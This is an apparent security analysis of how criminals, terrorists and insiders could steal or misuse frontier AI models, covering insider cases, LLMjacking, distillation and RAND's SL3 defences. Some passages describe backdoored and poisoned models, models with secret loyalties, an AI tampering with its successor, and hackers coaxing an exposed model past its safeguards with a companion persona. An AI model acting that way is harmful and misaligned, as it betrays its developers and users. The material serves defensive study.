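| Employee of C&M Software, a Brazilian company that connects banks to a payment system, 2025 | Hackers, according to police | About $2,800 | About $140 million taken from banks' accounts |
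| CrowdStrike employee, 2025 | Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, an extortion group | $25,000, according to the group | Screenshots of internal systems, after which CrowdStrike dismissed the employee |

The bribes that worked were mostly small, and went to people with modest pay and access to other people's accounts. A researcher at a frontier laboratory is paid much more. The $1 million that RAND allows for a syndicate's entire operation is about two and a half years of the OpenAI engineer's base salary, excluding shares. An employee who accepted it would risk prison and the loss of a career worth far more. Debt, anger or fear could still lead a particular person to accept.

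The cases apply better to a laboratory's lower-paid staff and contractors. A help-desk worker may be able to reset a researcher's password, and a worker at a data supplier may know what tasks a new model is being trained to do. They may not be able to open the model's weights, but either could give a hacking team its first account. In the Brazilian case, police say one employee sold his login details for little money and then followed the hackers' instructions inside the system.

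Gangs have used extortion mainly where the reward was cash or cryptocurrency. In December 2004 robbers held the families of two Northern Bank employees hostage and forced the men to help remove £26.5 million from the bank's Belfast headquarters. Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it, and no one has been convicted of the robbery itself. If the police were right, a terrorist organisation had enough people and planning skill to coerce insiders at a well-guarded institution.

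A similar gang would first have to find a laboratory employee with enough access. An employee who could read the full weights might be able to copy a one-terabyte model over a fast, unrestricted connection in a little over two hours, so holding the employee's family hostage for one night could be enough. The plan would fail if copying required a second person's approval or if the system limited outgoing traffic. The employee would probably call the police as soon as the family was safe, so the gang could not keep the theft secret for long.

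A terrorist group may find a sympathetic employee who wants no money. In 2010 Rajib Karim, a computer specialist at British Airways, corresponded with Anwar al-Awlaki, a leading figure in al-Qaida's Yemeni branch, about using his position to disrupt the airline's computers and get a bomb onto a plane. A British court convicted him in 2011 and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. The plot needed no advanced research, and the group would have known how to use his help. A terrorist group without engineers could make less use of a sympathetic AI researcher, unless the researcher was willing to carry out the attack.

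### Whether remote hiring has made planting easier

Since 2024, the greatest challenge to the low score for candidate placement has come from North Korea. The North Korean state has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities, mainly to earn wages for the government. The method works in several steps:

1. The worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity, often with an altered photograph and an invented employment history.
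2. The worker, or a helper, attends the video interviews.
3. The company sends a laptop to an address in the country where it thinks its new employee lives.
4. An accomplice there connects the laptop to the internet and installs software through which the worker controls it from abroad.

In one case, Christina Chapman kept such laptops at her home in Arizona. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that involved more than 300 companies and brought in $17 million.

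KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise online deception, said in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews and background checks with a stolen identity and a photograph altered by AI. KnowBe4 noticed malicious software on the new laptop almost immediately and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. The case shows that monitoring can limit what a new recruit can do, even after a fake applicant has passed a security company's checks.

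Some of the workers have done more than earn wages. American prosecutors have charged four North Koreans with using remote jobs to steal about $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies. In another case, prosecutors said that someone abroad had used a fraudulently obtained job to open restricted technical files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some workers were copying source code and holding it to ransom.

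AI has made the deception easier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operators who could barely write code or professional English were using its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the work. The same year, a researcher at the American security company Palo Alto Networks who had no experience of altering images made a false face for live video interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer.

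A criminal syndicate could assemble most of this without a government's help. In November 2025 a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, pleaded guilty in an American court over a business that supplied stolen identities to North Korean workers. But a state has a large advantage because it can train thousands of workers, control where they live and punish those who run away, while a gang would have much less control over freelancers it hired.

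As in hacking, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If a group sends 50 applications for remote jobs, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an offer, its chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. If only one job in ten gives useful access, the chance of a useful offer is about 10 per cent, still a score of 1. With 120 applications it would be 21 per cent, just enough for a score of 2. AI makes it easier to send that many, but an employer that spots one false identity may recognise the others. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

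RAND's score of 1 therefore looks too low for remote support, contract programming and other jobs with limited access. It is probably still about right for placing someone on the team that trains or stores a frontier model. Those jobs are few, often require working in an office, and go to people already known for their work in a small field. An impostor can use AI to help answer interview questions, but cannot easily use it to produce former colleagues who will vouch for them.

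### The Google engineer and the OpenAI recording device

The clearest proven case of an insider stealing AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019, began copying confidential files in 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the networks that connect them and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

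While still employed at Google, Ding negotiated to become the chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but the government need not have ordered it. There is no sign that a criminal organisation was involved, or that anyone had planted him at Google.

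Ding did not need to hack anything. He seems to have succeeded for many months because he was allowed to read the files and Google's systems did not stop the way he moved their contents. But an ordinary gang has no supercomputer to build, so it could only have sold such files.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. The case is unproven. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports the allegation that he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room that he had no permission to enter. Company leaders used the room to discuss confidential research and to meet government officials.

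According to the criminal complaint, he installed the recorder on 28 September after planning for more than a month with ChatGPT and an internal AI agent (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). OpenAI's security team found it two days later in a routine sweep. The Hacker News also reports an allegation that he asked the company's agent which rooms executives used and where they met outside partners. An insider with such a tool can learn in minutes what might take an outsider weeks of observation, though the questions may also leave a record for investigators.

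Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a Saudi AI venture. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until he received his shares. Ortutay and Marcelo noted in October that prosecutors had not said what he wanted to do with the recordings. He is not charged with acting for anyone else.

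Prosecutors have since also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Investigators allegedly found dozens of recordings, many of which might contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content (Focal News, 2026, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*). If this is true, much of the recording had already taken place when the sweep found the device.

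Alfozan's lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and stresses that prosecutors have not charged him with sharing trade secrets. By mid-October, neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that he had leaked anything. Prosecutors treated his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia as a sign that he planned to flee, but the defence says he bought it more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a family visit during paternity leave. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to have a citizenship interview.

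His lawyers later argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse, who had initially refused bail, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on 3 December.

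The method alleged in the Alfozan case is within a syndicate's reach, whatever the court decides. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 4 for secretly placing a portable device in a target's premises, the same score as for bribery. A recorder in the right room could capture an algorithmic secret without the thief opening any protected files. As with stolen research notes, a criminal group would then need someone who could recognise a valuable idea, in this case in hours of conversation.

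### What an infiltrator can do besides copying files

An infiltrator can make algorithmic secrets easier to use by explaining what a stolen document leaves out, such as which experiment failed and why the team changed its plans. Even an infiltrator who will never see the weights can help hackers reach them by approving a false login, installing malicious software or connecting a device. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

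Tampering with a model could do more lasting damage. *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A simple form of subversion is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write secure programs except when working on a certain company's files, where it would add hidden flaws.

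Some tampering needs no infiltrator, because developers collect much of their early training data from the internet, where an attacker can plant text in advance. *AI Integrity* cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But an outsider cannot be sure that the developer will collect the documents and keep them after filtering, or that training on them will have the intended effect.

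An insider can work on the later stages of training, where the data are mostly private. They can study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. In one experiment, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. An insider could also replace a finished model with a tampered copy, but a developer can detect this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's.

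The most ambitious form is a secret loyalty, in which a model works for the attacker in many situations without waiting for a trigger. *AI Integrity* judges that current models cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. Such a model would be valuable in an AGI race because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. An attacker who corrupted one model might therefore influence its successors without staying at the company.

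*AI Integrity* ranks states as the most likely to tamper with a model. It rates insiders as moderately likely because they have access and knowledge but face severe punishment. It also rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, though less likely than states to succeed, and expects them to use crude methods such as planting text in public data. The remaining threat it lists is an AI system that tampers with its own successor. These categories overlap, since a government or terrorist group could recruit an insider.

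The paper leaves out criminals on the grounds that tampering offers them little profit. This may underestimate them, because a backdoor in a popular coding model could put flaws into thousands of companies' software, and a ransomware gang that knew about the flaws could exploit them for years. TeamPCP, which tampered with public software components to steal passwords, shows that financially motivated criminals will corrupt a shared product when it leads them to many victims. But altering a small component is far easier than training a reliable backdoor into a frontier model, and gangs already have plenty of ordinary flaws to exploit. To succeed, a gang would probably have to corrupt a member of the training team, and highly paid researchers are hard to bribe.

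### Whether insiders are the largest risk

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved considerable effort, but did not rank them above outside attackers. They gave a syndicate slightly higher scores for tricking employees than for bribing them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. The participants' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Vetting staff is on the agenda but not among the ten areas they rated most important. They were ranking useful projects, so the low place for vetting does not show that they thought insiders harmless.

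Data from other industries also suggest that deliberate insiders cause a minority of breaches. The American telecoms company Verizon attributed 35 per cent of the breaches in its 2024 report to people inside the victim organisation, but 73 per cent of those were mistakes, so insiders acted deliberately in about 9 per cent of all breaches. Verizon counted a stolen customer list and a stolen trade secret equally, so its figures may understate the risk from insiders at a laboratory whose most valuable property is what its researchers know.

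Insiders are much more prominent in the public cases at AI companies. Besides the conviction at Google and the charge at OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before moving to a rival. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 is the main known exception. But companies can identify and sue an employee more easily than an anonymous hacker abroad, so the public record probably exaggerates insiders' share of thefts.

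The same record contains little evidence of organised crime and none of terrorism. Ding acted for his own business and, the jury found, for China's benefit. The allegations at OpenAI involve contacts with Saudi officials, and the xAI case concerns an employee and a competitor. North Korea's remote workers serve its government. No criminal syndicate or terrorist group has been publicly confirmed to have recruited or planted anyone inside a frontier laboratory.

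Some of the employees who seemed to act alone could have been paid by someone who has not been found. Fahd bribed workers at AT&T for five years, and a single cryptocurrency payment for a research idea would be harder to notice. But gangs have repeatedly targeted support staff and suppliers, who are cheaper to bribe and easier to replace. A syndicate is more likely to get into a laboratory through a contractor who can reset a password than through a scientist who can explain how the model works.

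## Getting a model's abilities without its weights

A gang that wants a powerful AI model for fraud or hacking can get one without stealing it. It can buy access to a leading model, use a computer that someone else is paying for, download a model whose developer has published the weights, or train its own model on a better model's answers.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Security companies call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) behind most chatbots and coding tools. Sysdig, which coined the word, describes early cases from 2024 in which thieves copied passwords for cloud services, checked which models each account could use, and then tried to run them.

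Two years later, in September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the *Financial Times* that an underground economy was growing around access to AI. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), IT之家's Chinese account of the interview, reports that his colleagues had found sellers on the dark web offering models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, so that discount would bring the price down to $6. Developers look for abuse and close suspicious accounts, so some sellers promise a free replacement if that happens.

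Part of the supply is stolen. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports an investigation by Okta, a company that sells login systems. Malicious software, hidden for example in a copy of a popular video game, collects API keys (codes that identify a paying customer's software) and session tokens (small pieces of data that keep a user logged in). A thief who copies a session token can use the account without the password or the code sent to the user's phone. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and posted on Telegram in August. It found thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies.

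Other resellers open fake accounts to collect free trial credits. One service, Poison Claude, gathered $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business and passed its customers' questions on to Anthropic's models. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. In one month, Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses.

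Victims' bills show how much access a thief can get. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases investigated by Mandiant, the company's incident response unit. In some, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, as Sugue reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). That sum would rent nearly 1,400 AI accelerators for a day at $3 an hour each. The thief gets less computing than this because the provider's price includes profit, but a key stolen from a company can briefly give a gang more capacity than it could afford to own. Some victims lost $1 million before the access ended, according to David's *LLMjacking* (2026). Google also believes that stolen keys supply Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month.

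A criminal who uses such an account still depends on the developer, which can refuse requests, keep a record of them and close the account during an attack. The reseller may be able to read the requests, and buyers cannot easily check which model they are using. But the developer's records lead first to the victim whose key the criminal used, which Kirk notes makes attacks harder to trace.

### Hijacked computers

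Many companies run AI models on their own servers, and some leave them open to anyone on the internet. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like one of these exposed models, and unidentified hackers sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent was to search for new targets, exploit flaws in common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

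The hackers also tried to make the model ignore its safeguards. They told it that reading passwords was ordinary development work, and instructed it to play a devoted companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal. Because the decoy never carried out the instructions, Symantec learned what the hackers intended but not how well the tool works. Their plan would have let them avoid the cost of running a model, hide their identity and escape a commercial provider's bans.

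Many others were also looking for exposed models. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, mostly from scanners and people trying stolen keys. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoys run by another company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in a campaign that Techzine describes as a supply chain. One part of the operation searched for exposed models, and other parts checked that the models worked and sold access to them.

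Hultquist described a more ambitious method to the *Financial Times*. Criminals and state-backed groups break into a company's cloud servers and install a model of their own, as others have long done with cryptocurrency-mining software. A company that has just started using AI may not notice, because it does not yet know how much computing is normal. No developer can monitor a model run this way, although the server's owner can remove the intruders.

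The method could also spare a thief who had stolen a frontier model the expense of buying chips. But after going to so much trouble to steal the model, the thief would have to leave a copy on a machine whose owner might find it. A gang has much less to lose if it installs a model that anyone can download.

### Open-weight models

A group that downloads an open-weight model commits no theft, has no account that anyone could close and can remove the safeguards. The main disadvantage is that open-weight models lag roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models.

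Even that gap can disappear for particular skills. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), it was the first open model to top a leaderboard for programming websites, ahead of every closed model. One leaderboard is weak evidence about hacking or fraud. Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, because its weights alone would fill about 20 accelerators at one byte per parameter. A gang with modest means could still rent that many accelerators by the month, and a smaller model would be enough for most frauds.

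Developers and governments disagree about whether companies should publish weights this capable, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty programs. It collects a million programming problems and sends them to a stronger model (the teacher). It throws away the answers that fail a test and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. For each word of an answer, the student calculates how likely it was to produce that word, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the word more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to solve new problems as the teacher would.

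Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. A laboratory can distil its model more efficiently than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the model gave to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the words the model produced, and so gets less information from each answer.

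Many developers also hide the reasoning a model produces before it answers, since this is among the most useful material for training a student model. TechInformed reports that Google found one set of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make its Gemini model reveal this reasoning. Another trick is to ask a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

The student picks up the teacher's behaviour, including some of its mistakes, on the kinds of question the student's trainers asked. It does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training data, or the unpublished methods behind them. It gains little of any ability that the questions did not cover or that the teacher refused to show. The student must already be a capable model, because a weak one may learn to write like an expert while still getting hard problems wrong.

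### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In a joint advisory, the agencies claim that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation was "the core" of how the companies developed AI. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

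The agencies allege that the companies got access through cloud providers, through intermediaries that remove information about the customer, and through "transfer stations", grey-market services that get round the American companies' ban on users in China. Teams of developers allegedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

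In February Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, according to Reuters, it told American senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If the operators spread the work evenly, each account asked about 26 questions a day. An ordinary programmer might ask as many, so Anthropic could not have recognised the campaign from the volume of any one account.

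None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions for *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Moonshot had rejected the claim about Kimi K3 in July, when a senior manager, Huang Zhenxin, said the model's performance came from a new architecture and not from copying existing models. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of Kimi K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that other researchers said at the time that evidence of distillation was lacking. These statements came before the agencies published their more detailed allegations, and they do not rule out that Moonshot designed a new architecture and still trained the model partly on Claude's answers.

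China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusations as groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted on the accusations, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Some American companies share part of this view. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication.

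The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that being aware of a campaign is different from directing it.

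### Whether a syndicate could do the same

If the accusations are true, they show what established AI companies can do with research staff, large numbers of chips and strong models of their own. A crime syndicate might manage the first part, since resellers already open and steal accounts in bulk, but the training is much further from what criminals normally do.

Money is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose that each of the 28.8 million answers in the alleged Alibaba campaign was 2,000 tokens long, and that a million tokens cost $15. The 57.6 billion tokens would cost $864,000 at that price, or about $86,000 with a black-market discount of 90 per cent. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per active parameter for each token. For a student the size of Moonshot's older Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time, one pass through the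 answers would take

6 × 32 billion × 57.6 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations

If each accelerator performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 128 of them would finish in about 60 hours. At $3 an hour each, they would cost about $23,000. Even if failed attempts multiplied that several times, the syndicate RAND describes, which has $1 million to spend, could still afford it.

The syndicate's ten members are security professionals, however, and someone has to choose the questions, remove bad answers and test whether the student has improved. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies built elaborate systems to check whether American developers were feeding them spoiled answers. A gang would also gain much less than an AI company, which can sell a better model to millions of customers. The gang would use the model for its own crimes, and it might be only slightly better than the one the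 gang started with.

A gang can also use a model that someone else has distilled. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets some of Claude's abilities without opening a fraudulent account.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues gave OC3 attackers a score of 2 for distillation, meaning a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. That estimate now looks too low for copying one narrow skill. Open models are much stronger starting points than they were in 2024, and AI agents can write much of the training code. A gang would need only about 100 million tokens for 50,000 examples of a particular task, costing $1,500 at the same price. That many questions, spread over a few dozen accounts, would probably go unnoticed.

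Even a 2 seems too high for copying a whole frontier model. Companies with far more resources than any gang have allegedly been trying for two years, and the best open models are still months behind. No criminal group is publicly known to have attempted it. The attempts that Google blocked during 2025 came from private companies and researchers, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. A criminal attempt could easily have escaped notice if it was small, though a large one would have been harder to miss.

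### Access compared with possession

The differences matter most to a group that wants to do something a developer would stop. The costs below assume a model that fits on one server with eight accelerators.

| | Cost to the group | Abilities | Who can monitor it | Who can cut it off | Use for further AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or resold account | A few dollars to $60 a month | Those of the best public models, with safeguards | The developer, and often the reseller | The developer, at any time | Can write code and suggest experiments, but the group cannot alter the model |
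| Own model on a hijacked server | The effort of breaking in | Usually those of an open-weight model | The server's owner | The server's owner | The group can alter the model until the owner notices |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | About $17,500 a month | Four to eight months behind the best public models | The chip provider, to a limited extent | The chip provider, but the group keeps the model | The group can study and alter the model freely |
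| Distilled model | From a few thousand dollars to $1 million, plus skilled staff | Better than an open-weight model at chosen tasks | The developer of the teacher, while the group collects answers | The same developer, until the group has its answers | As for an open-weight model |
| Stolen frontier weights | About $1 million for the theft, then at least $17,500 a month | Everything the model can do, once the group removes the safeguards | The chip provider, to a limited extent | The chip provider, but the group keeps the model | As for an open-weight model, but from a better starting point |

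Anyone holding the weights can also generate as many answers as they like and see all the probabilities behind them, which are hidden from outside customers. A company or government could therefore distil the stolen model into its own far more efficiently than it could through an account. This is a large advantage for an organisation with data centres, but of little use to a gang that only wants to write convincing emails.

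### When stealing the weights would still be worth it

Cheap access lowers V, the value of a successful theft in the rule for deciding whether to attempt one, because the group gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best alternative. Suppose a gang could earn $10 million with a stolen frontier model before others caught up, and $9 million over the same months with an open-weight one. The theft would then be worth $1 million, which is what it costs to attempt. Even if the gang were certain to succeed and not get caught, it would only break even. A group therefore has no reason to steal the weights for ordinary fraud or most ransomware.

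This reasoning fails when the alternatives cannot do what the group wants. Resold accounts normally give access only to models that the developer has put on sale, and a group must be able to query a model to distil it. Stealing a model still in testing would also give a thief a longer lead. If a laboratory held a model for three months before release, and open models caught up four to eight months after release, a thief who took it at the start would have seven to eleven months before anyone could download an equally capable model. The thief would spend a few of those months getting it to work.

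Developers deliberately withhold some abilities from the public versions of their models. A developer may train a model to refuse questions about making biological weapons, and add a separate filter that checks requests and answers. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filter and fine-tune it to stop refusing. For a terrorist group planning one attack, a few correct answers might be more useful than years of access to the public version. Users of the public version sometimes get past safeguards with clever prompts, but the developer may notice and close the account. The weights would be less useful if the developer had removed the dangerous material from the training data, since the model might never have learned the answers.

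The last exception is a gang that wants to sell the weights to a government, which might pay far more than the model would earn in crime. A government would pay less if it can distil public models instead, but it can do so only if the American companies fail to stop it. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued that distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, better defences against distillation would raise the price a gang could ask for stolen weights.

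## How laboratories can defend against criminals, terrorists and insiders

SL3, the security level that RAND designed to stop most OC3 attackers, is the most detailed public plan for keeping crime syndicates and dishonest employees away from a model's weights. RAND offers it as a benchmark for security teams to adapt, not as a standard. A laboratory at SL3 needs everything in the two lower levels, including encrypted storage, hardware keys for logging in and an incident team on call day and night. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 slightly too strict and others slightly too lax.

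### What each SL3 measure blocks

Under SL3, a laboratory keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else, and employees cannot make extra copies. Otherwise, a researcher might copy the weights to a convenient server and forget about them, leaving a copy that is easier to steal than the official one. RAND's experts gave a syndicate a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success in searching for a less secure copy, and SL3 blocks this route. Having fewer places to guard also makes the other measures cheaper. Every route to the machines needs at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards also search for intruders, perhaps hourly, and for hidden devices, perhaps monthly. These precautions make an armed break-in harder, but a hidden recorder could run for weeks between monthly searches.

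Limiting how many people have access protects against bribery, extortion and candidate placement, and against hackers who take over an employee's account. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with strict limits on what comes out. No more than 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping a thief or losing control of their account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then 63 per cent with 1,000 people, about 10 per cent with 100 and about 2 per cent with 20.

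RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the laboratory limits access to the low tens of people. Others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A gang that obtains a short access list would also know exactly whom to threaten. And a limit on the number of employees with access may not cover the AI agents they run, which can have the same permissions as they do.

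Fewer people need direct access to a model's weights if they can use the model without reading them. A researcher who is training the model further can use a service that returns the results of its calculations but not the weights. Researchers who need to run their own programs can do so on a server that limits outgoing data, or in a room with no network connection where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. These arrangements block the simplest insider theft, which is copying the file. The security team still has to check each one closely, because a program that reads out only one weight per run can be used to copy a trillion-parameter model if someone can run it a trillion times.

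The interfaces also make safety research harder. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) give researchers full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rule. A laboratory would have to rewrite these tools or move the work to an isolated room.

One corrupt engineer could still change the software that guards the weights, so SL3 requires at least two people to approve any such change. Making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. A gang that holds one employee's family hostage would therefore have to coerce a second person, as the Northern Bank robbers did. The rule also fails if the second person approves changes without reading them, or if an emergency setting lets an engineer skip the approval.

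Monitoring is meant to catch thieves who get past these barriers. Software flags unusual amounts of traffic, long connections and model outputs that are not readable text, while people check samples by hand. The same systems are also used to detect distillation by customers, adding up activity across many accounts because any single account may look ordinary. RAND also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open. Anyone who accesses the file sets off an alarm. Many experts consider honeypots ineffective, but a fake file costs little.

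An insider programme is the main defence against employees who should not have been hired or who turn dishonest later. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems, and making sure employees know how to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A good reporting system might have stopped some of those thefts earlier. In the remaining cases apparently nobody had noticed anything, and the figure excludes thieves who were never caught.

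Supplier checks are meant to prevent attacks like TeamPCP's tampering with public software components and the breach at Mercor, the training-data company. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the laboratory. The laboratory also keeps a list of all its software and installs critical updates within two days on employees' devices and within seven on the systems that run its models. These rules are hard to follow completely because a small supplier may not be able to afford a frontier laboratory's level of security. Seven days may also be too long now that AI agents can find and exploit flaws quickly.

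SL3 also requires a laboratory to have an elite outside team try to steal the weights. The laboratory gives the team a large budget, its system designs and code, and an employee's login details, so that the test covers insiders as well as hackers. This is the only measure that tests whether the others work together. But a failed attack does not prove that the laboratory is secure, since another team might have found a way in.

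Finally, SL3 requires two independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if everything else fails. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if either layer fails. This protects against a thief who knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. If each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting through both. But if one administrator's account can switch off both layers, and the thief has a 5 per cent chance of taking it over, the overall chance rises to about 6 per cent. For protection against states, RAND recommends four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

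### Why a data limit protects weights but not ideas

A limit on outgoing data can make a large theft very slow. If a connection carries at most 1 megabyte per second, copying 1 terabyte takes

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds

or about 11.6 days. That gives a security team time to notice the theft, but a thief who stays hidden for two weeks still gets the whole model.

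The thief may not need the whole terabyte. If the model uses one byte per parameter, compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter cuts the transfer time to 5.8 days. RAND adds that part of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities, and advises laboratories to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. Transferring a tenth of a terabyte would take 28 hours.

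RAND's own examples are therefore much stricter. One limits yearly output to 1 per cent of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Another allows 400 kilobytes an hour. The next table compares how long it would take to copy the weights with how long it would take to copy a 100-kilobyte research memo.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB of weights | 100 KB memo |
|---|---|---|
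| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | A tenth of a second |
| 10 gigabytes per year | 100 years | About 5 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 15 minutes |

A laboratory can also limit how much data each researcher can copy. RAND mentions a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte of weights. All 50 working together would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the weights were enough.

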